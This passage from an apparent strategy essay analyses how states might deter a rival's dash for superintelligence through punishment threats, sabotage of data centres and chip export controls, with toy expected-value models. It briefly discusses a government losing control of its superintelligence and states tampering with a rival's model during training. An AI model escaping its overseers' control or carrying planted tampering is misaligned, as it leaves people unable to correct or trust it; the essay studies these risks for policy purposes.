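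MIRI expects sabotage of the project to be too weak, so MAIM would depend on the threat of broader hostilities, with a greater risk of uncontrolled escalation. It also argues that the original proposal contains a circular argument. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, but a state that cannot tell when a project has crossed the red line needs inspections before its threat can work. MIRI suggests that the state might have to threaten harmless AI projects, or things unrelated to AI, until the rival let inspectors in. Those threats would be punishment from the start. They would also be closer to compellence than deterrence, because the rival would have to change what it was already doing.

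### What the model leaves out

In the model, punishment follows only success. A state could instead threaten to punish any attempt, as the example of the valuable data centre suggests. The government's expected gain would then be p(1 − s)V − qH − K. With the original numbers, qH would have to reach only 45 to deter it, instead of 90, because the government would face punishment every time it dashed, not just the half of the time that it won.

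The model also gives holding back a value of zero, which is too high for a government that fears another state's dash. Suppose the government thinks there is a 30% chance that another state will get superintelligence unless it gets there first, and that this would mean a loss of 100. Success is now worth 130 to it, the prize plus the expected loss it avoids. To deter the dash, sabotage would need a 92% chance of working, or qH would have to reach 120. Assurance can lower these figures by making it safer to hold back. Pape doubted that economic inducements add much when the stakes are high, because they look trivial beside the territory in dispute, while Mueller thought that rewards and reassurance could work well in many cases. A believable promise of mutual restraint might do more than a payment, since it would address the government's reason for dashing.

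Governments may not weigh risks as the model assumes. MIRI points out that cautious leaders might hold back because failure is likely, even if the dash is worth the risk on average. It also thinks fear or ambition could push leaders to accept risks they would normally refuse. Where private companies run the projects, there may be no single leadership making the choice.

Finally, the model treats V and q as separate numbers, although a decisive advantage could raise V and lower q at the same time.

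## Why threats of punishment weaken once the project succeeds

The argument that a successful dash would escape punishment has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Success gives the winner a decisive advantage.
2. A decisive advantage leaves the threatener unable or unwilling to punish.
3. The government planning the dash foresees this.
4. Therefore the threat of punishment fails to deter the dash from the start.

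In the previous section's example, with a prize worth 100, punishment deterred the dash once its probability times its harm reached 90. A harm of 150 was enough if the government saw a 60% chance of suffering it. If success would cut that chance to 10%, the same harm would lower the value of the dash only from 45 to 37.5, and the harm needed to deter it would rise to 900. The harm from a trade embargo is unlikely to be nine times what a country expects to gain from superintelligence. The harm from a nuclear war might be, so much of the debate is about whether the loser's nuclear forces would still work.

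### How quickly a lead could become decisive

Reaching superintelligence a week before rivals would not by itself bring supremacy. Delaney points out that the advantage depends on the gap in capabilities, so anyone who expects a decisive one has to explain why a small gap would grow. Hendrycks and colleagues think it could grow through an intelligence recursion, in which AIs carry out successive rounds of AI research. If each round is fast enough and the gains do not soon level off, the leader's advantage would keep growing. They think even a recursion without explosive gains might give the leader an advantage that lasts for years. That advantage would not depend on any single weapon, because superintelligence would speed up all later military research. Delaney adds that the leader could use an early lead to interfere with its rivals' AI projects.

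Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", with no single moment at which one state could impose its will on the rest. He also expects it to arrive unevenly. Greater intelligence may bring limited gains in fields such as biology and strategic decision-making, which involve many interacting causes and much chance. Even where it helps, scientists still have to validate discoveries and factories have to make products, which could take years.

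The evidence so far does not settle this. The speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic is far below tenfold, but Hendrycks and colleagues are describing research that no longer needs people. Mazarr's point about factories is stronger, because it holds even if research becomes very fast. It applies less to software, since a better cyberweapon needs no production line.

Mazarr has also used the disarming-success argument. With two RAND colleagues, he objected to MAIM that a side that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then block the attack. That objection fits awkwardly with the slow transition he describes, in which neither side gets an absolute advantage. If he is right about the pace, the ability to block an attack would also develop slowly, and the rival would have longer to act.

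### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

The second premise is hardest to support when the winner would have to defeat a nuclear power's secure second strike. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed this problem in Foreign Affairs and in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A state could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once (a "splendid first strike"), cut the links between the rival's leaders and their weapons, or shoot down the rival's missiles. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will make any of these methods reliable.

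The political scientist James Fearon agrees in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, published by RAND and Perry World House). Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a country with a large AI lead might be able to carry out a disarming strike by the mid-2030s.

Missile submarines are hard to find because they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and the boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI might find them by combining sonar with magnetic readings and satellite images of the faint wakes they leave on the surface. Pimpale imagines enough radar satellites to watch the oceans almost continuously, laser satellites that could detect a submarine at depths of up to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones to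 follow it.

The submarines' owner would respond, perhaps by jamming sensors or playing recordings of submarines as decoys. Fearon mentions a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could move some submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. The attacker would have to find every submarine, since a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters near Iceland, but it never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union.

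Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which are easier to find. American satellites and other sensors already collect more data than analysts can read. AI could analyze all of it and greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to bomb. But either country could use cheap countermeasures that don't require AI, such as hanging netting over roads, building dummy launchers or driving the real ones faster.

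The American network for ordering a nuclear strike contains more than 150 systems, and some states' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to threaten such command systems, but also the hardest to assess, because defenders would use AI too. Fearon argues that a cyberattack would only gain time, since the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim repaired its network. Some states have also prepared to retaliate without their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister for the commander to open if a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system meant to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack had destroyed the national command.

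A missile defence system has less than 30 minutes to track and hit missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, and it has to tell warheads from decoys. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering a system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out a weapon that the other side adds. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender cannot keep up. He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the leading country, mostly by automating engineering and paperwork. He gives an example in which interceptors cost $100,000 and defence becomes the better investment.

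But a tenfold saving would only reduce a $10 million interceptor to $1 million, the price of the missile, and reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold saving. Even the tenfold figure looks optimistic. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI made both free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper production and parts. Some parts could become much cheaper. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can sell for over $100,000 and may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

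A disarming strike would also have to work the first time, without a full rehearsal. If the loser has 100 submarines and launchers, and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 37%. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could estimate the real odds, because the plan would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together. Pimpale replies that the strike need not be perfect, because missile defence could intercept the missiles launched by any survivors.

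Most academic strategists think a few surviving weapons would be enough to deter an attacker. But American policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so partial success in limiting retaliation is worth having.

AI could also help the side that is hiding. RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks it may work as a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Hendrycks and colleagues list such a machine among the superweapons that could upset the nuclear balance, because it could confuse the victim of an attack as well as the attacker.

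Large and varied arsenals would therefore probably survive a rival's early superintelligence, provided their owners adapted in time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could outpace this adaptation for a period. The gap would be hard to notice if the breakthrough were in software that analysed intelligence the leader already collected. Pimpale thinks a lagging state could build more silos and submarines for a while, but would eventually lose a contest in which the leader's costs kept falling and its own did not.

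### Whether the loser would still want to retaliate

Forces that survive can be used for punishment only if their owner is willing to fire them. Fearon compares conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but nobody invades it, because its government would run almost any risk to survive.

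Fearon concludes that getting advanced AI first would not allow a state to conquer a nuclear power. But this does not make it credible to threaten a state with punishment for racing to build advanced AI. A government might well use nuclear weapons if it faced invasion. It would have much less reason to use them against a rival that had just built a very capable model and attacked nobody, since the rival could fire back. Similarly, North Korea's arsenal has protected it from invasion but has not deterred South Korea from becoming rich.

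The loser could also be left with no punishment to threaten short of nuclear war. Under subnuclear dominance, the winner might be able to defeat cyberattacks and conventional strikes. The loser would then have to choose between starting a nuclear war and doing nothing, and the winner could reasonably expect it to do nothing.

### What the dashing government expects

Karl Mueller, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, treats leaders' beliefs about advanced AI as central to deterrence, and the model shows how much they matter. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the chance of punishment is 10% if success brings a decisive advantage, but the prize is worth only 40 and the chance of punishment is 60% if it doesn't. If punishment does 150 in harm, the expected value of success is 85 in the first case and −50 in the second. The dash is then worthwhile if the government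 thinks a decisive advantage is more than about 44% likely.

So the threat would deter a government that shared Mazarr's expectations, but not one that shared the expectations of Hendrycks and colleagues, which is the kind of government its rivals have most reason to fear.

Doubt might still restrain the United States. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that claimed to know where every Chinese nuclear weapon was, and would risk an attack on that basis. The president would probably need a great deal of persuading. The United States had a nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s and did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union, partly for moral and political reasons. But the government could race to build the AI first and decide what to do with it afterwards.

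Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. It might strike even if Fearon is right that the deterrent would have survived.

### Punishing while the project is incomplete

A threatener could avoid the problem by punishing the attempt before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could threaten things unrelated to AI long before a project goes online. In the model, punishing every attempt halves the threat needed, so a harm of 150 would deter the government if the chance of punishment were 30%. The chance would be 30% if, for example, the threatener had a 50% chance of noticing in time and a 60% chance of acting once it noticed.

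Delaney thinks a transition lasting months or years would probably give China time to notice an American dash. A faster one might surprise China, and a slower one might never produce a decisive advantage. China could also misread the signs, since many influential people there doubt that today's language models lead to superintelligence. Even after the model is finished, the threatener may still have time to act, because the winner would need to turn its AI into working weapons. Rivals would see the winner launching thousands of satellites to find submarines.

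Early punishment is also weak because harm already done gives the target no reason to stop. Suppose the threatener has imposed its penalty and the project is still running with an even chance of success. Finishing is worth 50 to the government, and might also free it from further penalties. To change the government's mind, the threatener would have to keep adding harm and promise to end it when the project stopped, and the government could retaliate in the meantime. A state that detected the project early enough might do better to sabotage it.

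### Committing to punish in advance

If the threatener would not want to retaliate after the rival had won, it could try to commit itself beforehand. Mueller discusses ways to do this, though his subject is deterring attacks on AI projects. Leaders can make public promises that would hurt them to break, or announce exactly what will trigger a response and what it will be. The most extreme method is to automate retaliation, as in the doomsday machine that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined. Mueller observes that leaders dislike giving up their freedom to choose, and that American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to carry out specific threats over the past decade.

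Commitment can help when the loser's forces would survive but its leaders might hesitate to use them, though not when its missiles no longer work. In the model, raising the chance of punishment after success from 10% to 30% would reduce the harm needed to deter from 900 to 300.

Choosing the trigger would also be difficult. Dead Hand was supposed to respond to a nuclear attack, which would be hard to mistake for anything else. Completing a superintelligence might look like any other training run, so an automatic response could miss it or start a war over a harmless model.

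The winner would also have trouble making credible promises. Delaney considers whether the United States could assure China that it would not use a decisive advantage to overthrow the Chinese government. The international pressures that normally make a state keep its word would no longer apply. The United States could write the promise into the AI, with rules that it must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build a replacement without those rules. Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such strict limits. If it refused, China could not punish the United States after a successful dash or rely on American assurances, so it would have more reason to act early.

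### Threatening what the winner still values

Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one, which would let the winner get its way with almost no harm to itself. A winner with only a decisive advantage might still lose valuable trade, or a city if a few missiles survived. Fearon thinks nuclear states will always have some way to keep a rival's cities at risk, because they can deliver bombs without missiles. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Preparations like this are dangerous in themselves. Winter-Levy warns that measures to protect nuclear forces, such as letting junior commanders order a launch, would also make accidents more likely.

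Threats of punishment are more believable when they forbid an attack than when they forbid building the AI. Mazarr argues that guaranteed retaliation was the true source of nuclear peace in the Cold War. He wants states to keep enough ways of retaliating that no one could expect to go unpunished for an attack made possible by superintelligence. An attack is a much clearer red line than a stage of research, and a country under attack is likely to want to retaliate. But this policy would still let a state race to build superintelligence. It would not help a state that expected to lose its ability to retaliate, or one that was mainly afraid of the AI itself.

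### If the winner loses control of its AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think competition could persuade leaders to accept a more than 10% risk of losing control of a superintelligence. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere. If a government did lose control, it might have no more power over the AI than its rivals did. Retaliating against the government's cities would kill people without stopping the AI. Attacking the data centres running the AI might help, but the aim would be to disable the AI rather than to punish the government.

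Fear of this outcome can deter a government even without any threat from abroad. If it thinks 20% of successes would end in loss of control, and counts that as a loss of 400, the expected gain and expected loss cancel out. Subtracting 5 for the attempt itself makes the dash worth −5. A rival might therefore do better to convince the government that the danger is real than to threaten punishment.

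The threat of punishment could make loss of control more likely. A government that expects success to protect it from punishment has a reason to finish quickly, and safety testing would prolong the period in which its rivals could still hurt it.

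## Threatening to sabotage or destroy the project

Threatening to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, as MAIM does, is appealing because a state that carries out the threat in time never has to retaliate against a superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy targets at present. Frontier development needs billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that their owners cannot easily put them underground. Most laboratories also have such lax security that well-resourced governments can get at their information. Critics generally accept that a state could do some damage, but doubt that it could do enough to stop the project, or that the threat would deter the rival.

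### How the threat works at each rung

The lowest rung of the escalation ladder is covert interference, which the victim may mistake for an ordinary fault. A government considering a dash knows that hidden enemies may spoil its work, so it expects a lower chance of success. The threat is credible because, as Delaney observes, states already treat cyberattacks as normal. But covert interference may not do much harm. Delaney suggests that a state could also tamper with a model during training, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the owner afraid to use the model for military work. The owner could check the model or train another, so a false claim would mostly cause delay.

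An overt cyberattack can do more damage than a covert one because the attacker does not have to hide it. It also shows the victim that another government has noticed the project and objects to it.

Physical attacks come next on the ladder. In Delaney's version, they escalate from untraceable damage to data centres, to the assassination of researchers, to conventional missile strikes, and finally to nuclear attacks on infrastructure. A missile strike can destroy a building and would clearly be an attack rather than a fault. But it could also start a war, so the rival may not believe the threat.

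Delaney expects a state to be much less likely to use the more severe attacks. The chance that denial stops the project, s, therefore depends both on whether the threatener would act and on whether the attack would work, and a rung that does well on one tends to do badly on the other. Some invented numbers illustrate this:

| Rung | Chance the threatener uses it | Chance it stops the project | Combined chance |
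|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Overt cyberattack | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Missile strikes | 20% | 90% | 18% |

If the threatener tried each rung in turn until one worked, and the chances on each rung were independent, s would be 58%. The chances probably aren't independent, because a government unwilling to launch a cyberattack will also be unwilling to fire missiles, so the true figure would be somewhat lower.

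### How much sabotage is enough

Leaving punishment aside, the dash in the earlier model is worth p(1 − s)V − K, where p is the chance of success without interference, V is the prize and K is what the government gives up by trying. It stops being worthwhile when p(1 − s)V falls to K, which happens at

s = 1 − K/(pV)

The fraction K/(pV) is the cost of trying as a share of the expected prize. When it is small, sabotage has to be almost certain to work to deter the attempt.

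| Case | p | V | K | s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.5 | 100 | 5 | 90% |
| Government fears that a rival will win | 0.5 | 150 | 5 | 93% |
| Government doubts its own chances | 0.2 | 100 | 5 | 75% |
| Protecting the project is expensive | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 60% |
| Fear of a rival and expensive protection | 0.5 | 150 | 20 | 73% |

The prize rises to 150 if the government thinks another state has an even chance of winning otherwise and counts that as a loss of 100. In every row, a threat that works 58% of the time falls short of what deterrence requires, though it comes close if protection is expensive. All these figures are estimates by the government making the dash, so a threatener with modest abilities might still deter a nervous government. One with excellent abilities might fail because demonstrating them would spoil them.

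### Delay instead of denial

David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI paper, expects sabotage only to delay a project, partly because developers would probably notice interference with a model early and lose only part of their work. He also thinks a cyberattack would struggle to reach enough of the hardware. He gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. It is generally regarded as a success, but it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. An AI project may use several kinds of chip in data centres run by different companies, and operators who spot an attack can turn off the power before it spreads. He thinks missiles and drones would also struggle to hit enough of the hardware. In the crisis exercises he had seen, mutual sabotage slowed both sides but stopped neither.

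If research speed is proportional to compute, losing 11% of the chips would lengthen a one-year dash by about six weeks. An attacker would have to keep about 35% of the chips out of action for the whole period to use up the American lead of six and a half months. Stuxnet may be a poor guide to the most damage sabotage can do, though, because its makers wanted to stay hidden, which presumably restricted how much they could break at once.

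Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this objection by setting a more modest goal for sabotage. They want MAIM to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement that they can verify. A delay is then worth having even if the rival never gives up, because the threatener can use the time to negotiate or catch up. This is a good argument for sabotage but a weaker one for threatening it, since a state can gain time by brute force without deterring anybody.

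Delaying the project by years would also probably take several attacks, each against a victim that had learned from the last. The victim would not have to start again from nothing, because its researchers would keep their knowledge. If a second attempt required the government to give up only 2 instead of 5, the denial needed to deter it would rise from 90% to 96%.

### What the rival loses by trying

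Mueller, Mazarr and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman raised a different objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they point out that a state would lose "essentially the same" thing by halting AI development as by being attacked, namely its programme. A government that expects to lose the programme either way may as well try to finish it. In the model, K is then zero and the formula gives s = 1, so only a threat that was certain to work would deter.

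K is unlikely to be exactly zero, because a dash uses money, chips and researchers that could do other things. But the objection is serious if compliance means giving up frontier AI altogether. Suppose a country's ordinary AI industry is worth 20 to its government, and an attack that stopped the dash would also destroy this industry. If the threat covers all frontier AI, the government loses the 20 by obeying, and sabotage needs a 93% chance of working to deter it. If the threat covers only a dash, the government keeps the 20 by obeying, and a 64% chance is enough.

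The objection has much less force against a narrow red line, which Hendrycks and Khoja propose. They would tie threats of sabotage to especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, so a rival could continue ordinary AI research and would have something to lose by going further. They add that the threat would be useful even against a government determined to race, since such a government might choose safer methods less likely to provoke an attack.

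But narrow red lines are harder to police. Abecassis thinks waiting for a recursion leaves almost no margin for error, because very little separates AIs that write software from AIs that produce a weapon capable of disabling a nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals time to respond. If they are wrong, the threatener would have to draw the line earlier, at something easier to observe, such as very large data centres. This would forbid more ordinary AI development, so the RAND objection would apply again.

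### The cost of protecting a project

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threat would impose costs even if nobody carried it out. A government that still wanted to dash would have to harden its project against attack, which would take money and effort away from research. In the model, this is the case where K rises from 5 to 20 and the denial needed to deter falls from 90% to 60%.

But hardening is also meant to make sabotage less likely to work. With an expected prize of 50, spending an extra 15 on protection pays for itself if it cuts s by more than 30 percentage points. Suppose sabotage would stop an unprotected project 85% of the time, which makes the dash worth 2.5. If hardening reduces that chance to 50%, the dash is worth 5, and the government gains by hardening. If hardening reduces it only to 60%, the dash is worth nothing. The cost of hardening therefore strengthens deterrence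 only when hardening reduces s by too little to justify that cost.

Time may be a bigger obstacle to hardening than money. Delaney points out that moving AI development into protected sites would take long enough that China might catch up. Rivals could also see some of the construction and attack before it was finished. These are good reasons to think that a government could not harden its projects in time if it began in the middle of a dash, but they are less persuasive if it starts years ahead.

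In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could harden its AI development, conceal its progress, and commit in advance to massive retaliation against anyone who attacked it. Developers might also spread their training over many sites, or move it after an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky but doubt that it is obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines, and it would keep open the possibility of a decisive American victory.

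### Whether the threatener would go through with it

The rival can also deter the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If American threats cut China's chance of using an overt cyberattack from 60% to 30%, and its chance of using missiles from 20% to 5%, s in the earlier illustration would fall from 58% to 41%, even though China's weapons would work as well as before.

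China may also have milder reasons to hold back. If it expects to follow closely behind, or to steal American models as they appear, it may never face a gap large enough to justify an attack. Delaney thinks Russia has more reason to sabotage, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. The dashing state would be worse off if more than one rival threatened it, since two rivals that each had an independent 58% chance of stopping the project would together have an 82% chance.

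Other countries might also object to sabotage, since governments and the public regard training AI models as a normal activity and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Rehman and his colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, arguing that the state pursuing total dominance is the coercive one and that threatening its project is self-defence. They expect norms to adapt, as they did to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. That could happen, and Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. But the threat has to be believable before a dash begins, and norms that change only once leaders are alarmed may change too late.

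The RAND researchers worry that poor intelligence about a rival's progress could lead a government to attack too soon. Hendrycks and Khoja agree about the danger but attribute it to the race for superintelligence rather than to MAIM, which would add inspections and discussions between governments. They are right that a frightened government might attack even without a doctrine that calls for it. But inspections and discussions need the rival's cooperation, and a government that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its work.

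### Stokes's report and the reaction to it

In August 2026, Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, published *Superpowers and AGI* at CNAS. It discusses what Washington should do if China seems likely to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) first or has already done so. One option is to "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" by physical infiltration or cyberattack (quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*). Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. His final option is to bomb the data centres, which he considers the most dangerous option and the most likely to escalate.

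CNAS formally recommends something more modest, that Washington rehearse an intervention in a scenario exercise and find better ways to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. Stokes said at an online event that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should examine such scenarios, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*. CNAS also recommends preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. Theft would leave the Chinese project running but shrink its lead, which is why one defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, calls stealing a model's weights arguably a form of sabotage.

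Much of the press reaction was hostile. TechRadar asked how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centres. Azernews reported that the magazine Futurism had called AGI a fantasy and warned that fear of it could justify preparations for war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, thought that striking data centres over how China might use them would be reckless and could start a war between nuclear powers.

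In China, the state-run newspaper Global Times compared the idea to terrorism. Its article *Military strikes on China's data centers?* stressed CNAS's ties to the American government, noting that one of its founders, Kurt Campbell, later coordinated White House policy on the Indo-Pacific, and warned that such ideas could become official policy. Chinese readers may therefore have taken the think tank's suggestions as a hint of what the American government would do. This might make a future American threat more credible, but the report cannot work as a deterrent by itself, because the American government has not said what would trigger an attack or promised not to attack if China complied.

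AGI would also make a poor red line. Hendrycks and Khoja call it a vacuous threshold that would not shape a rival's expectations. The Chinese newspaper Global Times made a related complaint, that Washington could label any supercomputer, chip plant, power grid or communications hub a strategic threat. A government that cannot tell which of its facilities are safe has more reason to protect or hide all of them than to stop any particular project.

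### Protecting one's own data centres

A threat of sabotage works only if the rival's projects remain vulnerable, and mutual deterrence requires one's own projects to remain vulnerable too. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar bargain in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney writes that a government that favoured MAIM might build data centres in remote places, away from critical military and civilian infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people. It might also choose not to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, so that foreign governments could see what its laboratories were doing and stop them without missiles. A government that preferred to race would instead harden its data centres and spread training among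 them.

Most advice to governments in 2026 favoured more protection for data centres. In response to Iran's March attacks on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, during its conflict with the United States, *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urged governments to disperse data centres geographically and treat them as critical infrastructure. *Securing the Stack* (American Security Project, 2026) calls continuity of compute a national security priority, because AI is spreading quickly through American government, defence and infrastructure, and an interruption could cause failures elsewhere. Both recommendations would make sabotage harder, though neither concerns a dash for advanced AI.

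This weakens another of Hendrycks and Khoja's arguments, that a rival would confirm its belligerent intentions if it hardened its project after ignoring demands for transparency and earlier escalations. Suppose China thinks there is a 20% chance that the United States is preparing a dash, and that a country preparing one would harden its data centres 90% of the time. If a country with no such plan would harden them only 10% of the time, seeing the United States do it should raise China's estimate to 69%. If fear of attacks like Iran's makes even peaceful countries harden their data centres 60% of the time, the estimate should rise only to 27%. A refusal to allow inspections would be more revealing, but companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to refuse them.

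Location adds to the problem. Three counties in northern Virginia, a short drive from the Pentagon, hold more than 300 data centres that carry an estimated 70% of the world's internet traffic, according to Defense.info. An attack on an AI project there could do enormous damage to other services that rely on these data centres, which would make it look like an attack on the country. If the largest training sites were built elsewhere, a government could protect its hospitals and banks while leaving its frontier AI open to attack. The separation would be imperfect, though, because chips that serve customers can also train models.

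Deliberately weak security would let in other intruders too. The original MAIM proposal is also meant to keep dangerous AI out of the hands of rogue actors, but a laboratory that is open to foreign intelligence services is probably easier for criminals to rob. AI companies would bear much of the loss from theft, and they have no obvious reason to accept it for the sake of strategic stability.

Governments could try to agree to keep their projects vulnerable instead of relying on neglect. The same commenter under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states that value mutual vulnerability might agree to centralise their compute, even if technology no longer required it, and share information about how much they have and how they are using it. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes a monitored system with a central body that could cut off access to the compute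 and models it controls. States could halt dangerous activity outside the system with collective off-switches or, in extreme cases, by intervening alone. An off-switch would stop a project more reliably than a worm and with less risk of war than a missile. However, a state would have to trust its rivals not to use the switch for their own advantage, and a government planning a secret dash would try to keep its project out of the switch's reach.

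## Withholding computing power, and how better algorithms erode it

A state can also stop a rival's project without attacking it, by denying it the inputs it needs. In the earlier model, denial of inputs lowers p, the chance that a dash would succeed without interference. With the original numbers, the dash was no longer worthwhile once p fell from 50% to 5%. Compute is the input governments have tried hardest to withhold, and the United States has restricted China's supply of it since 2022.

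### Why compute is the easiest input to restrict

Computing power depends on physical chips that very few companies can make. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's H200 chips, and a few other companies, such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, supply the machines that advanced chip factories use. A government with influence over these companies can restrict the supply of chips and machines to a whole country. It can't restrict algorithms in the same way, because a researcher can explain them in an email.

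Officials can also measure computing power. American regulators use a unit called total processing performance (TPP), calculated by multiplying a chip's top speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. Large groups of chips use a lot of electricity too. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

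Refusing to sell chips is also less dangerous than sabotage, because the state never has to enter the rival's territory or networks. It need not cost much either. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia's sales of licensed data centre chips to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026, about 2% of its revenue. But a government has to keep enforcing the ban against smugglers, middlemen and its own exporters.

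### American controls on China in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, has tightened and loosened the restrictions several times. After it banned sales of the best chips to China, Chinese companies began renting them in other countries. An October 2023 rule prohibited exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of AI chips, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts.

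In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained banned. In January BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. One condition capped a product's shipments to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. By the end of May the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026).

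Beijing then kept many of them out. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because China had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters story that Republic World published as *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. China wants to reduce its dependence on American technology. A government about to dash would probably have taken the chips, so this is some evidence that Beijing was not planning a dash. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping H200s to China.

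Two days later a new BIS rule came into force that closed much of the rental market. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips anywhere if they know the data centre using them will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. About 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips provide that much. Data centres already above this limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except when American companies ship them and report the shipments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

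Congress was preparing to go further. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* describes the bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as good as Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to carry a tracking mechanism. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines, making it harder for China to replace the chips it cannot buy.

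Some restricted chips have reached Chinese developers anyway. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. Asianet Newsable's *New US Rules Restrict AI Chip Exports To China And Embargoed Nations* reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the November rule the first good-faith effort to close loopholes in a year and a half, but that its effect will depend on enforcement by the Commerce Department, which had resisted introducing it. The US government has also treated chip sales as something to bargain over with Beijing, which is closer to a trade penalty than to denial.

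### How a fixed limit wears away
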